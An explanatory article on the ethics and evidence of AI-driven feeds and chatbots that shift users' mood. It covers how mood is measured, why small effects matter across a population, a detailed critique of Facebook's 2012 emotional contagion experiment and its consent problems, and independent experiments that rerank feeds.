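# Consent and oversight for AI systems that shift population mood

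## What it means for an AI system to shift a population's mood

Population mood is the average and spread of feeling across a large group of people, such as all the users of a social media platform. Psychologists use the word *affect* for what a person feels at a given time, such as anger, sadness or calm, and "mood" here means affect that lasts for hours or days. Elections and epidemics shift the mood of whole countries, and software may too. Automated systems choose much of what people read online, chatbots talk with hundreds of millions of people, and a company can change either kind of system for all its users at once. Such a change can affect users' mood without anyone intending it, and users often aren't told about it. Product changes therefore raise questions familiar from medical research about who agreed to take part and who checked the plan beforehand.

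### Choosing what people read, and talking to them

Feed ranking is the automated choice and ordering of the posts a user sees. A typical ranking system scores the available posts by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent) and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The system does not write posts, so any effect it has on users' feelings comes from which posts it shows them. A user who sees more angry posts may become angrier. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, the spread of an emotion from one person to another who sees it expressed.

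The evidence that ranking steers attention is fairly solid. In a randomised experiment reported in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people browsed frozen copies of Reddit's page of trending posts. A post's rank steered their attention, although they rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. Rank made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or good they judged the top ten posts to be. Ordering can therefore change what people look at without their noticing, but whether it changes what they feel needs separate evidence. Users believe that it does. Participants in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) described unpredictable emotional shifts that left them unprepared for upsetting content, and some thought the algorithm meant to harm them. The paper treats these accounts as folk theories. They are poor evidence of how the ranking works, though good evidence of what using a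 feed is like.

A chatbot reaches feelings more directly, because it addresses one person and answers what that person has just written. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusts a chatbot's manner with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity at a chosen strength. The vectors turn up or down "relationship-seeking", which is behaviour that invites a personal bond, such as claiming feelings or showing signs of investment in the user. In a calibration study, the researchers had 297 UK adults judge conversations at settings from −1.5 to +1.5 to check whether people noticed the change and whether the chatbot still made sense at the extremes.

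A ranked feed passes on other people's emotions, so changing one user's feed can alter what that user posts and therefore what their friends read. A chatbot conversation usually stays private, which limits the spread but also hides the effect from outsiders.

### Experiments, A/B tests and releases

Comparing users with non-users gives only weak evidence of whether an AI system changes people's mood. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively, whereas heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher wellbeing. But people with small offline social networks were also more likely to use chatbots mainly for company, and small networks are associated with low wellbeing regardless of chatbot use. The chatbots may therefore have made people unhappy, or people who were already unhappy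 may have sought them out.

Random assignment avoids this problem. A lottery decides who receives which version, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later gap too large for luck to explain must come from the difference in treatment. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared standard non-experimental methods with their own randomised results and found that the non-experimental methods were biased in unpredictable directions.

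In a deliberate experiment, investigators randomly assign people to different conditions to answer a question of general interest, usually with a plan to publish. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product to choose between them, usually without telling the users. A release gives the new version to everyone. It affects the most people, but its effects are the hardest to measure because there is no ready comparison group. Occasionally a gradual release provides a substitute. Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used that rollout to estimate that Facebook had worsened students' mental health. Allcott and colleagues build on that result but note that Facebook had no news feed at the time.

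A user may see the same thing on screen in a research study, an A/B test or a product release. Consent rules treat the three differently because those rules, of which the US Common Rule is the best known, apply to research. Companies generally rely on their terms of service to run A/B tests, and a release counts as ordinary business. The boundary is not always clear. Facebook's 2012 emotional contagion experiment was published in a scientific journal, although participants had agreed only to the terms of service (*Emotional Contagion*, in Bit by Bit). Most platform experiments are never published in a journal. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes them as typically undisclosed and impossible for others to reproduce.

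Research ethics has three standard safeguards. Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part knowing what the study involves and being free to refuse. Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers did and why, which matters most when the researchers had to withhold information. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that approves or refuses a study before it starts. Researchers can still study feelings under these safeguards. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika, a companion app, with people who played word games. It asked for the chat logs only at the end, because participants might have written differently if they had expected someone to read them, and those who declined did not have to share their logs. Enrolment also lets researchers screen volunteers. In *GenAI-DBT*,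 Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned away volunteers with marked depression or any suicidal thoughts from a chatbot trial and gave them mental health resources instead. An unannounced A/B test has no enrolment step at which to screen people, and as Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out, consent, opt-outs and debriefing become harder to provide as the number of people grows.

### Words, moments and surveys

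Researchers measure how people feel in three main ways, and much of the disagreement about AI and mood comes from treating those measures as interchangeable.

The cheapest way to measure mood is to analyse the emotion words in what people post, since the text already exists. The classic technique is to count words from a fixed list, often the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) dictionary. It works badly for individuals. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) drew on four studies that asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. Their answers and the emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how the writers felt, so the posts contained some trace of those feelings.

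Word counts used to compare places can even correlate with well-being in the wrong direction. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared 1.53 billion tweets with telephone surveys across 1,208 US counties. Counties whose residents used more of LIWC's positive words tended to have *lower* life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation). Much of the error came from a few very common words, including "lol" and "love", which appeared more often in less happy counties. A model trained directly on the survey answers reached a correlation of 0.62.

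Sentiment analysis of online posts can work well for tracking a group's mood from day to day. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2022) compared 268,128 mood reports, collected over 20 days from readers of an Austrian newspaper, with posts on the newspaper's discussion forum. The daily share of readers in a positive mood and the daily sentiment of the posts had a correlation of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.97). The sentiment score averaged the results of LIWC, a word-counting program, and a machine-learning classifier. With LIWC alone, the correlation was 0.74.

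Individual errors apparently cancel out when mood is averaged over a whole community and followed from day to day. That makes the method more trustworthy for tracking a nation's mood than for judging an experiment, because the intervention being tested may change people's vocabulary without changing their feelings. In a trial by Ye and colleagues, students practised mindfulness with either a general chatbot or one that followed a structured therapy curriculum. The second group's messages became much more positive, which taken alone would have suggested a large emotional benefit, but self-reported mood did not differ significantly between the groups. The study, which 42 students finished, could have missed a modest real difference in mood.

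Better software narrows part of the gap between estimated and self-reported feelings. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) had people describe everyday events and rate their own feelings. A word list's estimates of how pleasant the feelings were correlated with the ratings at 0.318, and a language model's at 0.640. Even the team's full system reached only 0.236 when estimating how agitated or calm people were.

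Momentary self-reports avoid guesswork by asking people how they feel. In this method, which clinical psychologists call ecological momentary assessment, researchers prompt people repeatedly during daily life and record their experiences as they occur (*Beyond Her*, 2026). OECD guidelines (2025) advise that questions about affect are most accurate when they cover a short period, such as 24 hours. Self-reports still require a comparison group, though. In the study by Quan and colleagues, 19 users rated their feelings before and after talking to an emotional-support chatbot, and pleasantness rose by about half a point on a nine-point scale. It rose by 1.3 points in conversations that began in a low mood and fell slightly in those that began in a high mood. But people who report an unusually low or high mood tend to drift back towards their normal state whatever they do next. Without a group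 that did something else for those few minutes, we can't tell how much of the gain the chatbot produced.

Wellbeing surveys measure things that change more slowly, such as life satisfaction, depression, anxiety and loneliness. The OECD guidelines distinguish a person's evaluation of their life from affect and from a sense of meaning and purpose. These surveys come closest to measuring the harms that worry clinicians and lawmakers, but they may miss a miserable afternoon. Some studies use both kinds of measure. *Beyond Her* pairs frequent mood reports by emoji with a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two. The distinction matters in practice because a warmer chatbot could in principle improve users' mood in every conversation and still leave them lonelier by the end of the month. A company that checked mood only at the end of each chat would wrongly conclude that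 the chatbot had helped them.

### A small shift in a large population

Researchers express effects in standard deviations so that they can compare studies that use different questions. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much people differ from one another. In a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. An effect of 0.05 SD would move the average score on an IQ test, where the SD is 15, by three quarters of a point.

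Measured effects on mood can be small. Allcott and colleagues paid consenting Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. The surveys asked how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, so the measure falls somewhere between momentary affect and lasting wellbeing. The longer break improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the many outcomes it had tested. Business Today (2026) translates the result as about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, the average psychological intervention in a meta-analysis that the researchers cite had an effect of 0.27 SD.

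A shift of 0.05 standard deviations (SD) hardly matters for one person, but it might matter for a population. If a hypothetical distress score is normally distributed and the threshold for severe distress is 2 SD above the average, 2.28% of people are above the threshold. If a change to a feed or chatbot then raises everyone's score by 0.05 SD, the threshold is only 1.95 SD above the new average, and 2.56% of people are above it. This is an increase of 0.28 percentage points, or about 12% in relative terms. Among 100 million users, about 280,000 more people would be above the threshold.

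The reasoning goes back to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. According to *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders*, he proposed in 1985 that the many people at small or moderate risk may account for more cases of a disease than the few at high risk. In *When is a ‘small effect’ actually large and impactful?*, Carey, Ridler and colleagues applied the same reasoning to anxiety and depression in simulations. They wanted to explain why services for young people were struggling with demand during the COVID-19 pandemic while population studies kept reporting "small" changes.

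But the figure of 280,000 assumes, among other things, that distress follows a bell curve. Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades*, examined 21 years of US answers to a six-question distress scale. Most people score near zero, and the number of people at each higher score falls roughly exponentially. About 3.6% reach the cut-off for severe distress, compared with well under 1% in a bell curve with the same average and SD. Shifting the exponential curve up by 0.05 SD, about a fifth of a point on this scale, puts around 160,000 more people per 100 million above the cut-off. The conclusion still holds, but the effect is a little over half as large.

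The example also assumes that everyone's mood shifts equally, which may not be true of real populations. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, an analysis of surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that as average weight rose, the heaviest women gained most and the lightest barely changed. Mood effects may be just as uneven. In exploratory analyses by Allcott and colleagues, the Facebook result came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram result from women under 25. An average shift of 0.05 SD could include a much larger effect on people already close to the threshold for severe distress. It could also come entirely from contented people feeling slightly less so, in which case the number in severe distress would not change.

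The assumption about duration has the least support. Defenders of small effects often say that these effects accumulate, and some do. *Meaningful Associations Redux* gives the example of baseball, where a batter's skill explains almost nothing about a single turn at bat but a good deal about a season. Effects on mood may instead fade as people get used to what caused them. *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* argues that anyone who claims accumulation should demonstrate it, or at least offer a testable account that allows for habituation. A shift that fades in three days is different from one that lasts a year, even if both measure 0.05 SD at first.

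A result from a sample may not hold for a release to everyone. Allcott and colleagues caution that the effect of quitting a platform could differ if many users left at once, because a person who quits alone leaves friends behind on it. National statistics are unlikely to reveal the effect of a release afterwards. In the US data that Tomitaka and colleagues analysed, average distress rose from 2.4 points in 2012 to 2.8 in 2013, then fell to 2.5 in 2014. Both changes are larger than the fifth of a point in the example, so a shift as small as the example's could go unnoticed in the yearly figures if the system were released to everyone on the same day. Detecting it would take a randomised comparison with thousands of participants.

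## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment of 2012

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in several hundred thousand users' news feeds to see whether the tone of the users' own posts would change. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results almost two and a half years later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), under the title *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was his graduate student there.

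The experiment tested two competing theories. If emotions are contagious online, people who see fewer happy posts should become less happy. But some researchers had suggested that friends' good news makes people feel worse about their own lives, in which case seeing less of it should make them happier. Nobody told the users they were taking part. When the press noticed the paper in June 2014, the lack of consent got far more attention than the findings.

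### How Facebook changed the feeds

Facebook picked 689,003 people at random, by user ID, from those who viewed the site in English. The paper mentions no other condition for inclusion. Facebook ran two experiments at the same time from 11 to 18 January, one hiding positive posts and the other hiding negative posts. Software used the LIWC word list to classify a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word and negative if it contained at least one negative word, so a post could count as both.

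Each participant had an omission rate between 10% and 90%, based on their user ID. If the rate was 30%, each post of the targeted kind had a 30% chance of being left out whenever the participant loaded the feed. An omitted post might appear on the next visit, and it stayed on the friend's own page. The experiment did not affect direct messages.

Hiding posts, whatever their tone, removes some of a person's news about their friends, and that alone might affect what the person writes. Each experiment therefore needed its own control group, whose feeds omitted the same share of posts at random. The share differed between the experiments because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Hiding 10% of positive posts removed 4.68% of the feed, while hiding 10% of negative posts removed 2.24%.

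At the top omission rate of 90%, the experiment would withhold about 42% of all posts when reducing positive content and 20% when reducing negative content. In a public defence of the study, Kramer described it as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content". That description fits the low rates much better than the high ones. Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley who wrote a critique of the design, notes that the paper reports neither the average share of posts removed nor its distribution.

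Each of the four groups had about 155,000 people who posted at least once during the week, or roughly 620,000 in total. About a tenth of the participants therefore apparently posted nothing and contributed no data on emotional words. They would include anyone who reacted to a gloomier feed by not posting that week.

### What users wrote

The researchers calculated the percentages of positive and negative words in each person's posts and compared each treated group with its own control group. The groups had not differed in the week before the experiment. During the experiment, all four differences were in the direction expected from emotional contagion. The last column of the table was recalculated from the published t values.

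| Posts hidden | Words counted | Change (percentage points) | Printed t | Printed P | Printed d | d implied by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | −5.63 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 | < 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

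A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand. The participants wrote about 122 million words, or just under 200 each. The largest effect in the experiment was therefore about one fewer positive word for every five people over the week.

Two of the printed statistics do not fit the others. One is a value of Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. The t statistic is the same difference divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference is. For two groups of n people each, d is approximately t × √(2/n), and with 155,000 people per group √(2/n) is about 0.0036. A t of 2.71 therefore implies a d of about 0.01, ten times the printed 0.001. A misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation, since the same formula reproduces the other three values of d. The other inconsistent statistic is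 a P value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect. It is printed as below 0.003, but a t of 2.19 gives a P of about 0.03.

The main finding holds despite both errors, because chance is a very poor explanation for the two largest effects. But the evidence that hiding negative posts made people use more positive words is much weaker than the paper suggests. Kramer and colleagues also relied on the 0.001 again in their conclusion, arguing that even an effect that small would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

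The treated groups also wrote less, so the researchers analysed percentages of words instead of counts. People who lost positive posts wrote 96.7% as many words as their control group, a fall of six or seven words per person. People who lost negative posts wrote 99.7% as many. (The printed test statistics are again odd, because the much smaller drop has the larger z score.) The effect on how much people wrote may have been the more useful result for a company that depends on its users to post. The journalist Robinson Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook’s Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, noted that Facebook had learned at least one way to get people to write more.

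The emotional word counts cover only the week of the experiment, so the paper offers no evidence that the change lasted beyond 18 January.

### Whether anyone's mood changed

Kramer and colleagues concluded that the emotions friends express online "influence our own moods". They had not asked anyone about their mood, so the conclusion depends on LIWC counts reflecting how people feel, which critics doubted from the start. John Grohol, founder of the website Psych Central, objected that the program gives "I am not happy" a positive score because of the word "happy". Such errors would have affected both which posts Facebook hid and how the researchers measured the result.

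Later studies of individuals have mostly supported doubts about whether word counts measure emotion. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) compared word frequencies with a separate measure of emotion for 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2. *The Language of Well-Being* recorded the speech of 185 participants for a week and had them report their emotions four times a day. It found no significant association between the LIWC scores of their speech and their reported emotions.

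A very large sample does not solve this problem. Kross and colleagues, who found that emotion words on Facebook do not track their writers' feelings (see above), also ran simulations with increasing numbers of observations. Significant relationships between words and feelings emerged, but in three of the six models the relationships were in the wrong direction.

The method works better when people set out to describe an emotional experience. In *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested five word lists on several kinds of text. When people described the best and worst events of their lives on camera, the scores for positive versus negative language correlated with their own ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. In more than 3,000 transcripts of strangers getting to know each other, no correlation with self-reports held up across both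 halves of the data. Facebook posts are probably closer to these conversations, and the posts in the 2012 data were also short, at about 40 words each.

Averages over whole populations are more reliable, as the Austrian newspaper study showed, though not for every kind of word. *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (Garcia, Pellert and colleagues, 2021) compared 1.5 billion British tweets with a weekly mood survey. LIWC's sadness words tracked reported sadness well, with correlations of 0.69 in the first period and 0.67 in the second. Its positive words barely tracked happiness, with correlations of 0.30 and then 0.04. In the Austrian forum, Pellert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 for positive words and 0.03 for negative ones. A word category that tracks mood in one setting may therefore not track it in another, and the biggest change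 in the Facebook experiment was in English positive words, the category that barely tracked happiness in Britain.

Garcia and colleagues also found that tweets with sadness words were 75% more likely than others to refer to a third person. People often write about other people's feelings. A Facebook user who sees fewer of their friends' happy posts has less happy news to write about and could use fewer positive words without feeling any different.

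Imitation is another possible explanation. Kramer and colleagues argued that it could not be the whole explanation, because hiding positive posts also made people use more negative words. Panger replies that hiding positive posts raises the negative share of the posts that remain. If no post is both positive and negative and a user loses half the positive ones, the negative share of the feed rises from 22.4% to about 29%, and a user who copied the prevailing tone would sound more negative. This reply is weaker if many posts were both. If 22.4% of the positive posts also contained a negative word, hiding positive posts would leave the negative share unchanged, and with more overlap the share would fall. Kramer acknowledged the overlap in a 2015 email to Panger but did not know how large it was.

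The reported effect of 0.02 SD is therefore a poor guide to the effect on people's mood, which could have been smaller or larger. If people only imitated what they read, their mood did not change at all. If the feeds changed people's words only by changing their mood, and words and mood correlate at 0.1 to 0.2, then a shift in mood would show up in words at a tenth to a fifth of its size. An effect of 0.02 SD in words would then imply 0.1 to 0.2 SD in mood. That seems too large, given that quitting Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 SD in the study by Allcott and colleagues. Still, anyone who cites 0.02 SD as proof that the experiment hardly affected people's feelings is relying on the same doubtful measure as the paper.

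### Other evidence of online contagion

Other studies have looked for contagion without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' posts and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining. Since rain in one city shouldn't directly affect people in a dry one, this is fairly good evidence that emotional expression spreads between friends. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang observed Twitter users without manipulating what they saw, citing the ethical problems of the Facebook experiment. They compared the emotions in users' tweets with a statistical baseline meant to remove some of the confounding factors. Observing users avoids the consent problem of altering feeds, but without random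 assignment it is harder to rule out that people who follow each other already feel alike.

Emotions may differ in how readily they spread. Kramer and colleagues found that hiding positive posts and hiding negative posts had effects of similar size. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reports that expressions of joy were more than three times as likely to trigger more joy as expressions of anger were to trigger more anger, and that fear and surprise hardly spread. These estimates come from a statistical model, not an experiment, and live chat is a different setting from Facebook.

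All of these studies measure what people write, so they share the main weakness of the 2012 experiment. They strengthen the evidence that emotional language is contagious online, but add little evidence about mood. The obvious remedy is to ask people how they feel while they use a feed, as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) did with anger and sadness.

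### Who agreed and who reviewed

The paper's claim to informed consent rests on Facebook's Data Use Policy. Kramer and colleagues wrote that the work complied with the policy because software sorted the posts and no researcher read them, and that every user had accepted the policy when opening an account. This is not informed consent as research ethics defines it, because the participants did not know what the experiment involved and had no chance to refuse it. Robinson Meyer pointed out that the paper also does not mention telling them afterwards.

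The policy did not mention research at the time of the experiment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, compares versions of the policy in its case file, *In re: Facebook*. The version in force in January 2012 dated from September 2011 and listed uses such as security, measuring advertisements and suggesting friends. In May 2012, four months after the experiment, Facebook added "internal operations, including troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement". Even the new wording would have been a weak basis for consent, because it covers what Facebook may do with information about its users, and the experiment also changed what those users saw.

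Two of the three researchers belonged to Cornell, but the university's institutional review board did not assess the experiment. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) reproduces Cornell's statement explaining why. (The Laboratorium is the blog of James Grimmelmann, a law professor and one of the study's main critics.) Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not user data. The board concluded that Hancock was "not directly engaged in human research" and that the university did not need to review the project. It did not judge whether the experiment was ethical.

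Cornell's account of the two academics' role does not quite match the paper. The university said they took part in initial discussions, analysed results and helped to write the paper. The paper's note on contributions credits all three authors with designing the research, and only Kramer with analysing the data. If Hancock and Guillory helped to design the experiment before it ran, it is harder to treat them as merely receiving someone else's findings, although "initial discussions" is vague enough that it could include design work.

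The journal PNAS required authors to have approval from their institution's review board and to confirm that all participants had given informed consent. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, was worried about the study's ethics. The researchers told her that Cornell's board had approved the study as work on a "pre-existing dataset", and she decided that the journal should not second-guess the board. The word "approved" was misleading, since the board had only decided that it had nothing to review. Nobody outside Facebook is known to have assessed the risks to users before the experiment began. Facebook referred to an internal review but gave few details, and Kramer acknowledged that the company's review practices had "come a long way" since 2012.

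PNAS then published an unusual warning about its own paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that consent and a chance to opt out are best practice under the US Common Rule, which PNAS expects its authors to follow. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the rule when it collected the data. Verma defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been "fully consistent" with the principles of consent and opting out. The notice also corrected Guillory's affiliation, which had listed only a later post in California and omitted Cornell. PNAS told the *Washington Post* that it did not intend to investigate further.

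### The case against the experiment and the replies

Besides the missing paperwork, Grimmelmann objected that the study did not meet even Facebook's standard for advertisements, which it labels so that users can recognise an attempt to influence them. He summarised the study as an attempt to "see if we could make you feel bad without you noticing". That is a fair description of the half that hid positive posts, but the other half hid negative posts and, if the contagion theory is right, made people feel slightly better.

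Kramer replied that the team had never meant to upset anyone and that the effect on participants was the smallest that statistics could detect, but conceded that the paper's benefits may not have justified the anxiety it caused. The psychologist Yarkoni, in *In defense of Facebook*, called the effects tiny and their real-world impact negligible. Yarkoni likened them to making American men a twentieth of an inch taller on average, a comparison that The New Atlantis quoted and criticised. The statistician Gelman (2014) agreed that such a huge sample is mainly useful for detecting tiny effects, and added that it may help to get a paper into a top journal.

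The small size of the effect is a weaker defence than it looks, even apart from the problem of measuring mood by counting words. Facebook learned how small the effect was only by running the experiment, but consent and review have to be settled beforehand. At that point, the researchers were prepared to hide up to 90% of positive posts from some people's feeds, and their paper reports no screening for depression. Kramer and colleagues also argued in the paper that small effects can have large consequences on a network of Facebook's size and might matter for public health. If they are right, the small effect on each person does not settle whether anyone should have reviewed the experiment.

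Others defended the experiment because Facebook filters everyone's feed anyway. Fiske attributed the same reasoning to Cornell's board. Puschmann and Bozdag's *All the world's a laboratory?* gives an example that helps the defenders. In an earlier study of how information spreads, Facebook researchers had blocked some posts at random for a pool of about 250 million users. But Puschmann and Bozdag do not agree that being common makes a practice acceptable. They also reject the argument that hiding posts is not manipulation because Facebook added nothing to the feeds. They favour an account of persuasion in which influence is manipulative, however small its effect, when people have not chosen it and the persuader conceals the intention.

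The defence they take most seriously concerns openness. In *Nature*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (not the journalist quoted above) and 32 co-signers called the experiment controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that it made no sense to let companies study their users for profit and then punish the one that published what it found. Puschmann and Bozdag agree that public anger could push such research out of sight, though they conclude that industry should move closer to academic standards. The warning has some merit, since *Bit by Bit* reports the view that companies kept running experiments like this one and just stopped talking about them. That is a reason to be careful about penalising publication, but it doesn't show that the users had consented.

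### Complaints to regulators

EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on 3 July 2014, within days of the first headlines. The FTC can act against business practices that mislead consumers. EPIC alleged that Facebook had deceived its users by not telling them that it ran behavioural tests on them and shared their data with university researchers. It also alleged that Facebook had breached a settlement with the FTC that barred the company from misrepresenting how it handled personal information.

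Both parts of the complaint had weak points. Cornell denied that its researchers ever had access to user data, which undercuts the claim about data sharing. EPIC itself said the settlement took effect on 27 July 2012, six months after the experiment, so it could apply only to what Facebook did or told its users after that date. The charge that Facebook failed to disclose the testing was stronger, because its policy in January 2012 did not mention research.

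The Laboratorium's *The Facebook Emotional Manipulation Study* (2014) lists the letters that followed. Senator Mark Warner wrote to the FTC on 9 July. Grimmelmann and the law professor Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the FTC, PNAS and the federal Office for Human Research Protections on 17 July, and to the attorney general of Maryland in September. In Ireland, where Facebook had its European headquarters, the data protection commissioner announced an investigation. Canada's privacy commissioner also looked into the study. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which could fine companies up to £500,000, said it would speak to Facebook and the Irish authority, but a legal blog that EPIC cites doubted that the office had any power over a company based in Ireland.

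These complaints appear to have led to no penalty. Neither EPIC's case file nor the Laboratorium's list of documents records a fine, an order or a finding that Facebook broke the law by running the experiment. Facebook designed a new internal review process for its research and announced it in October 2014.

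## Independent experiments on social media feed ranking

Facebook could run its 2012 experiment because it controlled the feed. Outside researchers rarely have that control, but they can alter the feed in a participant's computer browser through an extension, a small program that reads or changes web pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, describes the usual steps. The extension captures the posts the platform has sent, reorders them and adds anything the researchers need, such as a survey question. Participants install the extension themselves, so researchers cannot enrol them without their knowledge.

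### What Twitter's ranking put in front of people

An extension can also record a feed without changing it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used one to find out what Twitter's ranking added to the feeds of 806 American users. Over two weeks in February 2023, their software collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding the page. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated the twenty or so tweets in random order. They judged the emotions of each tweet's author, reported how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

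The engagement ranking selected angrier tweets. Compared with the chronological selection, the anger that authors expressed was 0.47 SD higher and the anger that readers felt was 0.27 SD higher. Readers also felt slightly more anxious, sad and happy, by about 0.1 SD each. Among political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 SD for expressed anger and 0.37 SD for felt anger. The ranked tweets contained more hostility towards opposing political groups (0.24 SD) and made readers think worse of their own political opponents (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms keep the versions that bring users back, but it made readers both happier and angrier.

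The study provides little support for the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking increased the time people spent on the site. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they get.

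Ranking by what users say they want can create a different problem by reducing hostility unevenly. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the tweets participants said they wanted, it became less angry and less hostile. But almost all of the hostility that disappeared had been aimed at the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

These figures describe reactions to single tweets. A reader may feel angry at one tweet and forget it by the next, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is not much like scrolling. The 0.27 SD effect is good evidence that the ranking selected material that made people angrier, but not of how they felt an hour later.

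### Moving hostile posts up and down

To test whether ranking affects mood, researchers have to change what people see during normal use. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), and the final version appeared in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

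Whenever a participant opened the main feed, the extension intercepted it and sent the posts to the researchers' server. Software picked out the political posts, and a large language model scored each one from 0 to 8, with one point for each of eight attitudes the post expressed. These included animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that scored at least 4 counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed. The server then returned the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds, which was the same for everyone.

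The 1,256 people who completed the study had all given informed consent. Of these, 727 took part in an experiment that pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 in one that inserted extra hostile posts. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds kept their original order. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days, which gave the researchers a baseline, and the treatment ran for the next seven. Pushing posts down cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Adding posts raised it by only 23%, partly because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts and had to take the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

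Short surveys, styled like posts, appeared in the feed and asked people to rate their feelings on a slider from 0 to 100. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower than the control group did. Those who saw more hostile posts rated both feelings higher by about the same amounts. Calm and excitement did not change significantly in either experiment.

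Although one experiment changed exposure four times as much as the other, the effects were the same size, probably because of where the surveys appeared. In the experiment that reduced hostile posts, the control group saw the survey after a hostile post, while treated participants saw it at the same position without that post. In the other experiment, treated participants saw the survey after an inserted hostile post, and the control group had no inserted post. Both experiments therefore compared people who had just scrolled past a hostile post with people who had not. The 5 points are best read as the immediate effect of a hostile post, and the average effect over a day was probably smaller.

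The survey after the experiment fits that reading. It asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, and the treated and control groups did not differ significantly. Piccardi and colleagues concluded that the emotional effects were probably short-lived. The question was also less precise, since it relied on memory and offered five answers from "never" to "all the time", so it could have missed a small but lasting change.

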